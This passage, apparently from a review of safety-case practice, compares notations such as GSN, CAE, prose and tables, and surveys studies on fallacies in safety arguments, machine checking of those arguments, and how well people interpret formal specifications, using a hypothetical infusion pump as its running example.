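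The clinician has the best chance of finding the mistake in the software branch, which she may think is outside her responsibility. If she opens the specification behind the proof and somebody explains the formula, she will learn when the counter resets. She could also ask what the pump does if a nurse requests the full amount at 2:58 and again at 3:01. The mistake would be even easier to find if the author had added a context box saying "Hour: from one o'clock to two o'clock, and so on", because any doctor could object to that definition.

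The standard recommends reviewing an argument in four stages: understand it, check its form, check that it is stated fully enough, and then try to defeat it. At the third stage a reviewer can demand a definition for any unclear term, but "hour" looks clear and is not among the words the standard warns about. An author who used CAE's concretion step would have a better chance of exposing the problem. The author would write "never more than 10 ml in any sixty minutes" and, below it, the supposed equivalent, "never more than 10 ml in any clock hour", so that a reader could compare the two rules in English.

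### Arguments without diagrams

Some people find diagrams of this kind hard to read, including Michael Holloway, a researcher at NASA. In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), he observes that lawyers and philosophers construct arguments for a living and write nearly all of them in ordinary prose. Researchers in both fields have experimented with diagrams, but these have not become popular. Holloway accepts the common criticism that prose can hide the structure of an argument, but says that it doesn't have to, and that the clearest safety case he had seen in earlier work was in prose.

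Holloway rewrote one GSN argument in five textual forms: plain prose, prose with labels such as "claim" and "evidence", an indented outline, a two-column layout like a school geometry proof, and a nested list in the style of the programming language LISP. In the geometry version he changed the heading "prove" to "establish", because safety arguments are rarely if ever deductive. A decision-maker could easily miss that distinction because the page looks like a proof.

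Nine years later, Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, proposed two forms for two kinds of reader. One, the monograph, is for assessors who know little about the system. It begins with the main conclusion and a list of the claims beneath it, works through the argument from the bottom up, and ends with a glossary. Each step gives the support before the conclusion: "Assuming that sensors from one production line behave alike, and having examined the calibration report, we conclude that the flow sensor never reads more than 5% low."

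The tabular form is for assessors who already know the field. Only the main argument changes, and the conclusion now comes before its support. Part of the pump argument would look like this:

| Label | Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The software never counts more than 9.5 ml in an hour | By examining the Lean proof and the record of installed software |
| P2 | The flow sensor never reads more than 5% low | Assuming that sensors from one production line behave alike, and by examining the calibration report |
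| P3 | The patient never receives more than 10 ml in an hour | Follows from P1 and P2 |

Heavner and Holloway draw their reasons from psychological research on reading. Newcomers to a subject remember more from a text that spells everything out, while people with some knowledge learn more when they have to fill in gaps themselves. They also advise authors to state each assumption only once, because repetition can make an argument seem stronger than it is. But the research concerns learning, recall and problem solving, and an assessor who remembers an argument well may still fail to notice that it is wrong. Heavner and Holloway consider the table useful partly because readers can skip the support for conclusions they already believe, but this is also a risk in a safety review, because mistaken beliefs are the ones that most need checking.

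Moving an argument from one form to another can also change it. The GSN diagram that Heavner and Holloway converted assumes that "all hazards have been identified". They keep this assumption in their table, but in their monograph they write "all software hazards", which excludes hazards such as a broken part. In his plain prose version of 2008, Holloway promises to show that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where his other versions have "eliminated" instead of the second "identified". These small slips in worked examples did no harm, but they are easy to miss.

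Holloway predicted that text would eventually become the main way to write safety cases, with diagrams in a supporting role. Wei and colleagues reported that graphical notations such as GSN were still the most popular approach in 2019.

### Do all readers see the same argument?

Supporters of GSN say its main benefit is shared understanding. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, an explicit notation can help developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities understand an argument, which improves their debates and can shorten the time they take to agree. Reviewers often complain that they must do "industrial archaeology" to dig an argument out of a long document before they can judge it. Wei and colleagues make the same case for GSN, and add that free text is often unclear and its cross-references interrupt the reader.

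It is reasonable to expect some benefit of this kind. The nurse on Ward 7 could object to the goal about the list because that goal was written down. But the people making these claims helped develop GSN, and they cite experience in industry as support. When Holloway wrote in 2008, nobody seemed to have run an adequate experiment comparing the notations.

Readers may also look at the same diagram and understand different things. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, examined an example from the GSN standard in which the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" has a context box that reads "Control System Definition". He found three plausible readings of the box:

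- The author claims that the system in use matches the definition. Someone then has to check this, because the argument fails if it is false.
- The author is only saying which system the argument is about, which cannot be true or false.
- The author is pointing to a document where the reader can find details. The effect on the argument is then unclear, because a reader might look up anything.

Graydon describes how this could cause a hazard to be overlooked. Two people each review part of a large argument in which a list of hazards appears in a context box. One reads the box as an explanation of the term "hazard list" and sees nothing to check. The other reads it as a claim that the list is complete, but assumes her colleague has checked that. Neither checks, and the system goes into service with a serious hazard missing from the list.

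The context box for Ward 7, which reads "adult surgical patients, one nurse to four beds", could cause similar trouble. The safety engineer who wrote it may have meant to limit the argument to those conditions, while a hospital board member may take it as an assurance that the ward has that many nurses. If the ward has one nurse to eight beds at night, the engineer would say that the argument does not apply then, but the board member would believe that it does.

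Graydon proposes that authors use context boxes only to define terms, and that readers read each term as if it were replaced by its definition. Anything that could be false would have to go elsewhere. He reworked a published argument for an insulin pump that had put the list of hazards in a context box. He added as a goal the claim that the hazard log contains all credible hazards. That goal needs evidence, as does the goal about the maker's list in the argument for Ward 7.

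The GSN community has not settled how context should be used. The 2021 edition of the standard, like the edition Graydon criticised, tells authors not to use context as support for a claim, but it also says that a contextual statement "makes an assertion". Adelard, whose software draws both GSN and CAE diagrams, allows context either to define terms or to describe the setting in which a system operates. CAE has no context element and so avoids this confusion, though Graydon notes that any informal argument can be vague for other reasons.

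His rule would have helped with the clock-hour mistake. It forbids two definitions of a term in the same place, so a definition of "hour" attached to the top goal would have applied to both the software and the drug. If the claims about both had used "clock hour", the pharmacist would have had to say whether 10 ml in every clock hour is safe, and it is not. But the rule works only if somebody thinks to define "hour".

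## Which errors does each method catch, and which does it miss?

A machine can find mistakes in an argument's form, but not in what its words refer to. The pump's engineers could rewrite their whole safety case in symbolic logic and have a machine approve every step, and the pump could still wrongly give a patient 20 ml around three o'clock.

### Errors of form and errors of meaning

A formal fallacy is an error in the form of an argument. Suppose someone argues:

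- If the flow sensor is faulty, the dose is wrong.
- The flow sensor is not faulty.
- Therefore the dose is right.

The dose could still be wrong for another reason, such as a drug at double strength. Graydon describes recognising this kind of reasoning error by replacing the terms with meaningless symbols and checking whether the flaw remains. Here the argument becomes "if A then B; not A; therefore not B", which is invalid whatever A and B stand for. The textbook he cites lists this error, "denying the antecedent", as one of eight formal fallacies.

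A proof checker would reject the step. The author could get it accepted by adding the premise "the dose is wrong only if the flow sensor is faulty", which makes the argument valid. But that premise is false, because a double-strength drug would also make the dose wrong. The checker can't detect this, though the nurse on Ward 7 could point it out as soon as she read the premise. The rejection helps because it makes the author write down the hidden assumption, so that someone who knows about drugs can object to it.

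An informal fallacy can be seen only by someone who knows what the words refer to. The clock-hour mistake is an equivocation, in which one word has different meanings in different parts of an argument. Aristotle described this fallacy in about 350 BCE. To show why a machine misses it, Graydon wrote a short program about a fictional company called the Desert Bank. The program is in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. In English, its two facts and one rule are:

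- The Desert Bank is a bank.
- A bank is next to a river.
- If X is a Z, and a Z is next to Y, then X is next to Y.

Prolog substitutes the Desert Bank for X, `river` for Y and `bank` for Z. Both conditions hold, so it concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river.

Each fact is true in the sense its author had in mind, and Prolog applied the rule correctly, but `bank` means a financial institution in the first line and the side of a river in the second. Prolog cannot detect the difference because it treats `bank` as a string of letters. A person who noticed it could use two symbols, `money_bank` and `river_bank`, and Prolog would no longer connect the two lines.

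A formal version of the pump argument could fail in the same way. If the engineers used one symbol, `hourly_max`, for both the software's limit and the limit in the dosing studies, a checker would treat the two limits as the same. If they instead defined each limit in terms of clock times, the formulas would differ, and the checker would not derive one from the other. A checker can therefore expose an equivocation only if someone has defined the term in enough detail to give its two meanings different formulas.

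Some informal fallacies look like good reasoning. Graydon imagines a householder who says there is no car in her garage because she looked inside and saw none. Her argument is sound because she would have seen a car, although people often call it a fallacy to conclude that something is absent because nobody has evidence of it. The argument "We found no more hazards, so there are none" has the same form, but hazards are harder to see than cars, and its strength depends on how well the developers searched.

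### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety cases to find out which errors occur in practice. Two came from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic in Europe. One argued that aircraft could safely fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other that Europe could safely manage its whole airspace as one system. The third, for a proposed radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, claimed that the clay would stay stable enough for at least ten million years.

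Two of the researchers read each argument separately and marked the reasoning they thought was faulty. They then agreed on which of their marks were real fallacies, and ended up with 45. The examples in this table are invented, and the last column follows Graydon's analysis of what a proof checker can do:

| Fallacy | Number found | How it might look for the pump | What a proof checker would do |
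|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | "Nurses' training is effective because we have written a training plan" | Accept it if the author states that a plan makes training effective |
| Ambiguous language | 10 | "Hour" has two meanings | Accept it if one symbol stands for both |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The author leaves out that sensors drift with age | Fail to notice the gap |
| Red herring | 5 | "The pump passed its tests, and its maker leads the market" | Ignore the maker's position unless a stated rule gives it weight |
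| Hasty generalisation | 4 | "Three nurses used the pump correctly, so all nurses will" | Accept it if the author states the generalisation as a rule |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | "The alarm is loud, so nurses will respond to it" | Reject it unless a stated rule allows it |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | "The pump is safe and the drug is safe, so they are safe together" | Fail to notice how the two interact |

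A checker can stop an author from taking a step that no stated rule allows, but it cannot test whether the rules themselves are good. Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of fallacy is strictly formal. The two reviewers could have reported formal fallacies, since the textbook they used for definitions includes them, but most safety arguments are inductive and offer few opportunities for such errors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often people would make them in deductive arguments.

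The case for flying aircraft closer together contained a typical wrong reason. One argument had the conclusion that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that someone had specified various aspects of the training, but a fully specified course can still be bad. The case for the whole airspace included a region-by-region argument that left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions, so the airspace could be unsafe even if every region complied with the rules.

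The total of 45 makes the arguments look worse than they were. Fifteen of the sixteen wrong reasons were the same inference, which the argument repeated. Both Eurocontrol cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues also chose these three from eight public safety cases because analysing them didn't require expertise in their fields. Their review is better evidence of which errors occur than of how common they are.

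It also shows how much one reader can miss. According to their tallies, only 8 of the 45 fallacies were marked by both reviewers, partly because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. But in the first Eurocontrol case, each reviewer found two ambiguous passages, and not the same two. In the waste case, one reviewer marked three fallacies and the other none, and they later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning, with the same form as the householder's argument about her garage.

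### Rushby's case for machine checking

Rushby sees these disagreements as a reason to use machines. In *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010), he asks how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice if a sound safety case were changed slightly so that it became unsound. A real case typically runs to thousands of pages. He proposes writing as much of the argument as possible in logic and checking it with a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. He expects this to be practical because the arguments in safety cases are large but simple.

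For the pump, the engineers would state a general rule that a device is safe if it handles every hazard on a list. They would then enter the list and, for each hazard, a premise that a specific document shows how the pump handles it. Each premise would count only after a reviewer had read and approved the document. The prover would then derive that the pump is safe and report every approval it used. If any hazard lacked an approved document, the derivation would fail.

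Rushby (2013) argues in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* that a machine should do most of the work of evaluating the reasoning, so that reviewers can concentrate on the premises, though that might still take a great deal of work. He had used a theorem prover to check a version of the ontological argument, which aims to prove that God exists. The reasoning passed, but he expects most readers to examine the premises very carefully.

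Rushby also wants reviewers to experiment with the argument instead of only reading it. They could switch off a premise they doubted and see whether the conclusion still followed. He tried this on the short safety argument that Holloway had rewritten in five textual forms. As soon as he began to formalise it, he noticed that a paragraph about the quality of the software's development was poorly connected to the rest. Someone reading the prose could easily have assumed that the paragraph supported the conclusion.

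Rushby then imagined a discussion between reviewers and developers. The reviewers worry that two hazards might occur together, so the developers add the combination to the list, and a premise that handling each hazard separately is enough. The reviewers doubt this and switch the premise off, and the proof fails. The developers reply that a similar system has worked well elsewhere. The reviewers doubt that it is similar enough, and the proof fails again. Finally, the developers argue that two independent lines of evidence are enough together, even though each is open to doubt. The reviewers agree to assume that at least one line holds, and the proof succeeds.

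In this exchange, the machine tracked which conclusions depended on which premises, which is hard to do by eye in a large document. It did not identify the combined hazard, and it could not assess the final assumption. The developers used "surely" to express a judgement about two doubtful lines of evidence, and a reviewer would have to decide whether to accept that judgement.

Graydon objects to giving people only the informal parts to review. For example, a premise might give the time a computer takes to finish a task, which engineers measured while nothing interrupted it. The figure may be accurate, but it is the wrong one to use if the system does interrupt tasks. A reviewer has to see how the argument uses the premise to notice this. Switching the premise off would show that the conclusion depends on it, but not how accurate the measurement needs to be.

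### Does formalising an argument help?

Graydon also looked for evidence of a benefit by searching four digital libraries for work on formal safety and security arguments. He selected twenty papers. Eleven proposed putting some or all of an argument's content into symbolic, deductive logic, while others suggested changes such as stricter rules for diagrams. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None of the twenty gave substantial evidence of a benefit.

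Only one of the papers tried to show that safety arguments contain errors a checker could find. It cited Greenwell and colleagues as evidence that logical fallacies are common, but the fallacies they found were kinds that a checker cannot detect without human help.

Formalising can also introduce errors. In two of the papers, Ewen Denney and colleagues set out the rules of GSN in mathematical notation and included a rule that one goal may not connect directly to another, although GSN allows this. A machine that enforced that rule perfectly would have rejected correct diagrams.

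Some of the papers give a reason for formalising. Charles Haley and colleagues divided security arguments into a formal part and an informal part that supported its assumptions. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to skip to the informal one. Haley and colleagues replied that the formal part shows which assumptions need testing. That is plausible, and Rushby's disconnected paragraph is a small example of what formalising can reveal. Graydon accepts that formalising may force people to state how they get from premises to a conclusion, but he sees no explanation of why this requires symbols.

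Graydon's survey is limited because he selected the papers alone and, when a search returned a long list, read only the first sixty results. A lack of evidence for a benefit also doesn't prove there is none, and he says he hopes the proposals will work. He adds that nobody knew how good human reviewers are at finding formal fallacies. He suggests asking one group of volunteers to look only for informal fallacies and another to look for both kinds, then comparing the time they take and counting the formal fallacies they miss. He also proposes a separate experiment on how well different readers understand formal arguments.

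Rushby agrees that experiments are needed. In 2010 he wrote that formalising is worthwhile only if unsound reasoning is a serious threat to real safety cases, and that he did not know whether it was. In 2013 he called his proposals speculative and suggested that researchers "try this out and see if it works". According to Graydon, Rushby was the only surveyed author to openly acknowledge that the benefit was still a hypothesis.

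Convincing trials remain hard to find. Rushby's later paper *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015) proposes that people first decide whether each item of evidence is credible enough, and then use deductive logic for the rest of the argument. His *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020) asks developers to be very sure that they have dealt with every doubt and objection. Somebody would still have to test whether these standards for a good argument help reviewers find mistakes. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues want software to find the fallacies, because manual reviews require expensive expertise. To find most of the errors reported in Greenwell's review, such software would need some way to interpret what the words mean.

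### Errors in the design

The evidence for machine checking is better when the subject is a design. Rushby reports that theorem provers have repeatedly found flaws in arguments he thought were obvious or "cast iron", which shows that a specialist can be certain of his reasoning about a design and still be wrong. His experience comes from formal verification, so it does not show that reviewers overlook formal fallacies in safety cases.

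Machines can also search more widely than people. Engineers who look for hazards by hand cannot consider every state a system might reach, so they follow the paths that seem most likely to matter. They may work forwards from a broken part to its consequences, or backwards from an accident to its possible causes. A model checker, an automatic verification tool, can examine every state of a model. When a rule fails, it also reports a sequence of events that breaks it.

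Suppose a programmer adds a cancel button to the pump. When a nurse cancels a dose, the software subtracts the whole dose from its counter, including any part that has already entered the patient. A nurse requests 6 ml, cancels after 5 ml, and then requests 10 ml. The counter reads 10 ml, but the patient has received 15 ml. Testers might never think of cancelling a dose partway through. If the model records both the counter and the amount delivered, a model checker will find this sequence. Someone who reads only the safety case would probably see a test report with no failures and have no reason to suspect the cancel button.

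Rushby also notes that many system failures come from the mechanisms that engineers add to prevent failure, often because parts fail in ways the designers did not expect. To verify such a mechanism, engineers must state exactly which failures it can tolerate. If the pump compares two flow sensors and stops when they disagree, the proof needs an assumption that the sensors never give the same wrong reading. The prover would accept this assumption, but an engineer who knows that dried drug builds up in both sensors can challenge it once it is written down.

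### Arguing for safety

Good writing has no effect on a proof checker, but it can persuade the reader of a safety case, and perhaps its author first. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) attributes to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson the criticism that safety cases tend to suffer from confirmation bias.

 

The bias can work without anyone lying. Every sentence in the pump's safety case could be true even if its engineers never asked which wards the pump would be unsafe on. In *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, the psychologists Wolfe and Britt study a similar habit in essays, where writers leave out information that favours the other side. In a safety case, this habit would leave out key evidence, which is hard to spot because the reader has to think of something that is not on the page.

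Symbolic logic does not protect against this, since the same engineers choose the premises. They also name the symbols, and Graydon warns that names mean nothing to a machine but can mislead people. A premise called `sensor_fully_tested` sounds reassuring even if the document behind it records only two tests.

Supporters of safety cases have answered the objection in different ways. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) argues that assessors read the same kinds of document whether or not the rules call them a safety case, so he expects any bias to affect both systems of regulation equally. He adds that, in decades of teaching logical reasoning, he has not really seen the bias affect how people assess arguments once they have learnt the subject. Both points concern the people who assess a safety case, but the objection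 applies at least as much to the people who write it.

Hawkins warns that developers who treat the safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after they have finished the system and to fall into confirmation bias. He thinks a good safety case also covers reasons the system might be unsafe, and that developers can include these without new notations or tools.

Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company BlackBerry QNX, suspected that the notation does matter. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), he ran an experiment to test whether the notation people use affects the structure of the arguments they write. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), he cites that work as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. He explains that an analyst who uses GSN sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. He calls this attitude very dangerous,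 citing the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft. But an analyst who writes in prose or CAE can set out with the same aim, so his explanation doesn't show why GSN in particular would lead to the bias.

His company's later experience suggests that the question matters more than the notation. Between 2010 and 2016, BlackBerry QNX prepared six assurance cases for its operating system, each in GSN and again as a network of probabilities. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the engineers kept GSN but began by recording every doubt they had about the system's safety, and then tried to eliminate each one. Hobbs distinguishes three kinds of doubt, which for the pump's flow sensor might be:

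- The claim is wrong: a nurse has seen a sensor read 8% low.
- The evidence is wrong: the technician calibrated the sensors with a faulty measuring cylinder.
- The evidence does not support the claim: the technician tested new sensors, but the ward uses old ones.

The company found more than twenty problems that its earlier assurance cases had missed. Some were trivial, but others took time to fix, and the company sent its certification body thirteen requests with plans for correcting them.

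One problem concerned a rule that programmers publish the results of an automatic check for code errors whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years, the company asked programmers whether they followed the rule. They said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018, the company asked whether they could think of any time someone had not followed it. Some said that people did not always publish new results after revising and resubmitting a change. This had worried them for some time, but they had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

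This is a company's account of its own work on one product, and it has no comparison group. Another review by the old method might also have found some of the problems. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he describes, but they had not.

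## Can people without training in logic check either one?

The engineers at BlackBerry QNX knew their product well, and they found its problems once somebody asked about their doubts. A hospital board member or a minister knows much less, but must both understand the argument that a system is safe and notice if the argument is wrong. People can do the first without the second. For example, a board member could correctly explain the pump's 10 ml rule to a colleague and still not notice that the software counts by the clock hour.

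Most of the relevant experiments on formal methods concern specifications rather than whole proofs, which is sensible because the specification is the part people have to judge for themselves.

### Judging a specification in a simple game

Researchers who use formal specifications often call them "interpretable", which suggests that people can read them and see how a system will behave. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this idea on 62 adults, including volunteers from the public and researchers from formal methods groups.

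Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about how things change over time. `G` means "always" and `F` means "at some point", and each can take a time interval. The pump's rule for a single clock hour could be `G[0,60](d ≤ 10)`, which means that the counter `d` is at most 10 at every moment from minute 0 to minute 60.

The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding any red players, who never move. Each question showed a starting position and a specification that limited what blue could do. Participants chose one of three answers:

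- Every plan that obeys the specification wins the game.
- Blue could obey the specification and still lose.
- No plan can obey the specification.

A doctor reviewing the pump's specification faces much the same question. The clock-hour rule falls under the second answer, because the pump can satisfy it and still overdose a patient.

After a tutorial and some practice questions with feedback, participants answered 30 questions and were paid for each correct answer. They averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged about 33%, and approving every specification without reading it would have averaged about 50%, because half of the specifications were good.

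The participants tended to approve specifications. Most of their answers were right when the specification was good and wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. A safety reviewer with this habit would miss unsafe behaviors that a specification allows.

Some questions showed the raw formula. Others showed it in English, with each condition on its own line, or as a decision tree, a chart that the reader follows from one condition to the next. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English version. Even in plain English, the reader has to think through everything the rule permits, so an AI tool that only translated formulas would still leave that work to the reader.

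Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 people who were familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases, with no significant difference, so a decision-maker would have learned little about whether their answers were correct by asking how sure they were. Familiarity with formal methods was weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28).

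These figures don't transfer directly to real reviews, and Siu and colleagues don't claim this. The game was new to everyone, and a wrong answer cost a participant less than a dollar. A real reviewer may have years of experience with similar systems and can ask the engineers what a rule means. But the specifications were only 17 to 49 symbols long, and the rules for most real robots would be much longer.

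The experiment was unusual because it tested whether people can interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that presented formal specifications as interpretable by people. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Does working through examples help?

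People might judge a specification better if they had to try it out first. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024, *STL*) tested this with 55 adults. Siu was on the team, so this is a follow-up from the same laboratory, not an independent check.

They used a teaching method called active learning, in which students carry out a task instead of only reading or listening. The game was similar, but there were only two possible answers: either every permitted path wins, or at least one can lose. Each person judged ten specifications, under one of three conditions:

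| Condition | What participants had to do before answering | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing extra | 62% |
| Active learning | Draw three permitted winning paths to approve, or one permitted losing path to reject | 66% |
| Active learning with feedback | The same, with software rejecting any path that broke the specification | 67% |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The differences between the conditions were not statistically significant, although people who had to draw paths spent about twice as long on the task. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments does not show that people improved, because the later one offered two answers instead of three and used different questions. The tendency to approve bad specifications was not significant this time either.

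In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification, even though the instructions said to draw only permitted ones. The people who drew them had misunderstood the specification or ignored it. But drawing permitted paths did not reliably lead to the right answer. When a specification was bad, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had found examples of the specification working but missed the one that would have shown it failing.

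The same could happen with the pump. A board member might try 4 ml at nine o'clock, 10 ml at noon and two 5 ml doses an hour apart. In each case the software follows the clock-hour rule and the patient is fine. The board member has understood the rule correctly, but only a case such as doses at 2:58 and 3:01 would show the rule's flaw.

One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal", trying to get caught. If the robot could not be caught, the participant checked whether it could reach the goal in time. Hobbs's colleagues similarly began with their doubts about a product. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people trained to find cases where someone follows the rules but defeats their purpose, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. Many boards already have access to such people, but whether their skill carries over to formulas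 is still unknown.

### What trained people get wrong

Training in logic helps, but people who have had some still make mistakes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while explaining linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that deals with the order of events. Neither he nor his audience, many of whom knew something about LTL, noticed it.

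The team then studied students and researchers over two years. The main tests covered 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 later students who explained their thinking aloud. Most questions were about coloured lights or a toy train. Here are some of the same misreadings, transferred to the pump:

| Formula, with words for symbols | What it means in LTL | A common misreading |
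|---|---|---|
| `d ≤ 10` | The counter is at most 10 at the first moment | The counter is always at most 10 |
| `alarm until reset` | The alarm sounds until a nurse resets it, and a nurse does eventually reset it | Perhaps nobody ever resets it |
| `alarm until reset` | The alarm may continue after the reset | The alarm must stop at the reset |
| `(eventually alarm) implies (always stopped)` | If the alarm ever sounds, the pump is stopped the whole time, even before the alarm | The alarm will sound, and the pump is stopped afterwards |

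About half of the 57 students made the misreading in the second row when they translated formulas into English, as did nine of the eleven who thought aloud. The error could matter to a hospital, because a formula stating that a reset will happen is a claim about nurses as well as the pump.

People found it harder to write formulas than to read them. The researchers got 15% of their translations from LTL into English wrong, and 28% of those from English into LTL. Both groups of students had error rates of about 24% for reading and 47% for writing. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". If an engineer made this mistake with the pump's rule, a prover could correctly prove that the counter is at most 10 when the pump is switched on, but the proof would not cover the rest of the day.

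Even a short requirement can be translated into logic incorrectly. In slides for a talk on the work, Greenman and colleagues use the requirement that a red light is on at exactly one moment. The correct LTL formula requires that the light eventually comes on and that, whenever it is on, it is always off from the next moment onwards. An easy mistake is to leave out "from the next moment onwards". Because "always" in LTL includes the present moment, the light would then have to be on and off at once, and no system could satisfy the formula.

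All of these people had some training, so we cannot tell from their results how a minister would do. The results do suggest that a short course would not make a minister a reliable reviewer. Rick Vinter, whose experiments Siu and colleagues summarise, studied computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. Short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Years of experience best predicted accuracy.

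Vinter also found that people bring habits from everyday language to formal rules. One habit is to treat a case as relevant because its description uses the same words as the rule. Suppose a reviewer is checking the rule "if the alarm sounds, the pump stops" against the pump's records. She might look up the times when the pump stopped, because the rule mentions stopping. But those records cannot show that the rule was broken. She needs to check whether the alarm was sounding at times when the pump kept running.

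Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found more favourable results among students taking a course on specification, who correctly interpreted 89% of the Z symbols tested, 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues point out that the highest score was for recognising symbols, which requires little more than memory. An official could learn the meaning of `≤` and `⇒` in an afternoon and still be far from able to judge a specification.

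Engineers in industry also report difficulty with formal methods. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann et al., 2023) surveyed 41 engineers at the German company Bosch, all with at least some knowledge of formal methods. Of these, 44% rated formal notation as hard to understand and 34% as easy. Among the 11 who called themselves experts, five found it hard and three found it easy. More of the engineers, 30 of the 41, rated finding contradictions between specifications as hard to some degree. These are the engineers' own ratings, not test results, and the experiments with the game give reason to be careful about how people rate their own understanding.

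A decision-maker needs to know what a formula means for the system in question. One verification expert at Bosch thought that formal notations are generally clear and precise, but that even experienced engineers can struggle with "really telling what the formula means for the system at hand."

Better explanations may help engineers understand the results of formal verification. In a second part of the study, 13 Bosch engineers looked at the raw output of a model checker that had found a fault, and later at output for a different system with a plain-language explanation and the relevant parts highlighted. Most found the explained version quicker and easier to understand. But the engineers always saw the raw output first, there was no comparison group, and the systems differed, so practice or an easier example could account for some of the improvement.

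### Tables, diagrams and written labels

For structured safety arguments, the closest experiments compare ways of presenting risks. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues gave people the same information about security risks to a healthcare network and an online bank, either as a table or as a diagram. The information described who might attack each system, which weaknesses they could use, what harm would follow and which protections would help.

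The researchers ran two studies, with 69 and 83 participants, most of them students. Each person used either a table or a diagram in the first study, and both in the second, but for different systems. Participants had about 40 minutes to answer questions such as what the most serious harm is that a certain kind of attacker could cause to confidential data.

Tables did better in both studies:

| Measure | Study | Table | Diagram |
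|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the correct items that people found | First | 89% | 73% |
| | Second | 88% | 68% |
| Share of people's answers that were correct | First | 86% | 80% |
| | Second | 92% | 82% |

Tables and diagrams differed most in how much people missed. A table puts all the threats in one column and all the protections in another, so a reader can scan the list or search it on a computer. In a diagram, the reader has to follow lines between symbols and may overlook a branch.

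In two earlier experiments by the same group, people thought visual methods worked better than text, although the methods performed about equally well. The capture-the-flag players also preferred a format that did not make them more accurate. A developer who asks board members which format they like best will learn what they are willing to read, but not which format helps them most.

Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, asked the narrower question of whether people understand diagrams better with icons or written labels. The diagrams showed messages passing between a hacker and the parts of a website. One group saw icons, such as a red triangle for a message that the hacker had added, and the other saw labels instead. The average scores were 17.1 out of 27 with icons and 17.9 with labels, and the difference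 was not significant.

Each group had only eight people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and it does not show that icons and labels are equally good. The group with icons was faster. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan put the time saved at 23%, but their total times, 860 and 1,029 seconds, give about 16%. The survey software recorded only group averages, so one or two slow readers could have produced much of the gap.

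Both experiments used models of security risks, not safety cases. A risk model lists what could go wrong and what would help. A safety case must also explain why the evidence supports its claims, and a diagram may show that chain of reasoning better than a table. Labunets and colleagues provide some support for Heavner and Holloway's idea of putting safety arguments in tables, but only for readers who want to look something up.

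Neither experiment asked people to find mistakes in the models. If the table for the pump listed three causes of overdose, a reader could get full marks by naming all three. A nurse who noticed that the table left out another cause, such as someone loading the drug at double strength, would score no better, although she would have noticed something much more important.

Labunets and colleagues review some other experiments that come closer to this problem. Stålhane and Sindre asked people to identify hazards using either diagrams or written descriptions of how people use a system. Those with the written descriptions found more threats involving the computer system and more ways the wrong patient could be treated. In later experiments with a different kind of diagram, text was better for finding threats connected with users' behaviour, while diagrams were better for finding threats inside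 the system.

This suggests the best format depends on the kind of mistake a reviewer is looking for. A written account of how a nurse prepares the pump might prompt someone to ask about the strength of the drug. A diagram of messages between the pump's parts would be better for finding the fault with the cancel button. Stålhane and Sindre concluded that the information has to stay at the centre of the reader's attention, and that just providing it is not enough.

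### How professionals check safety cases

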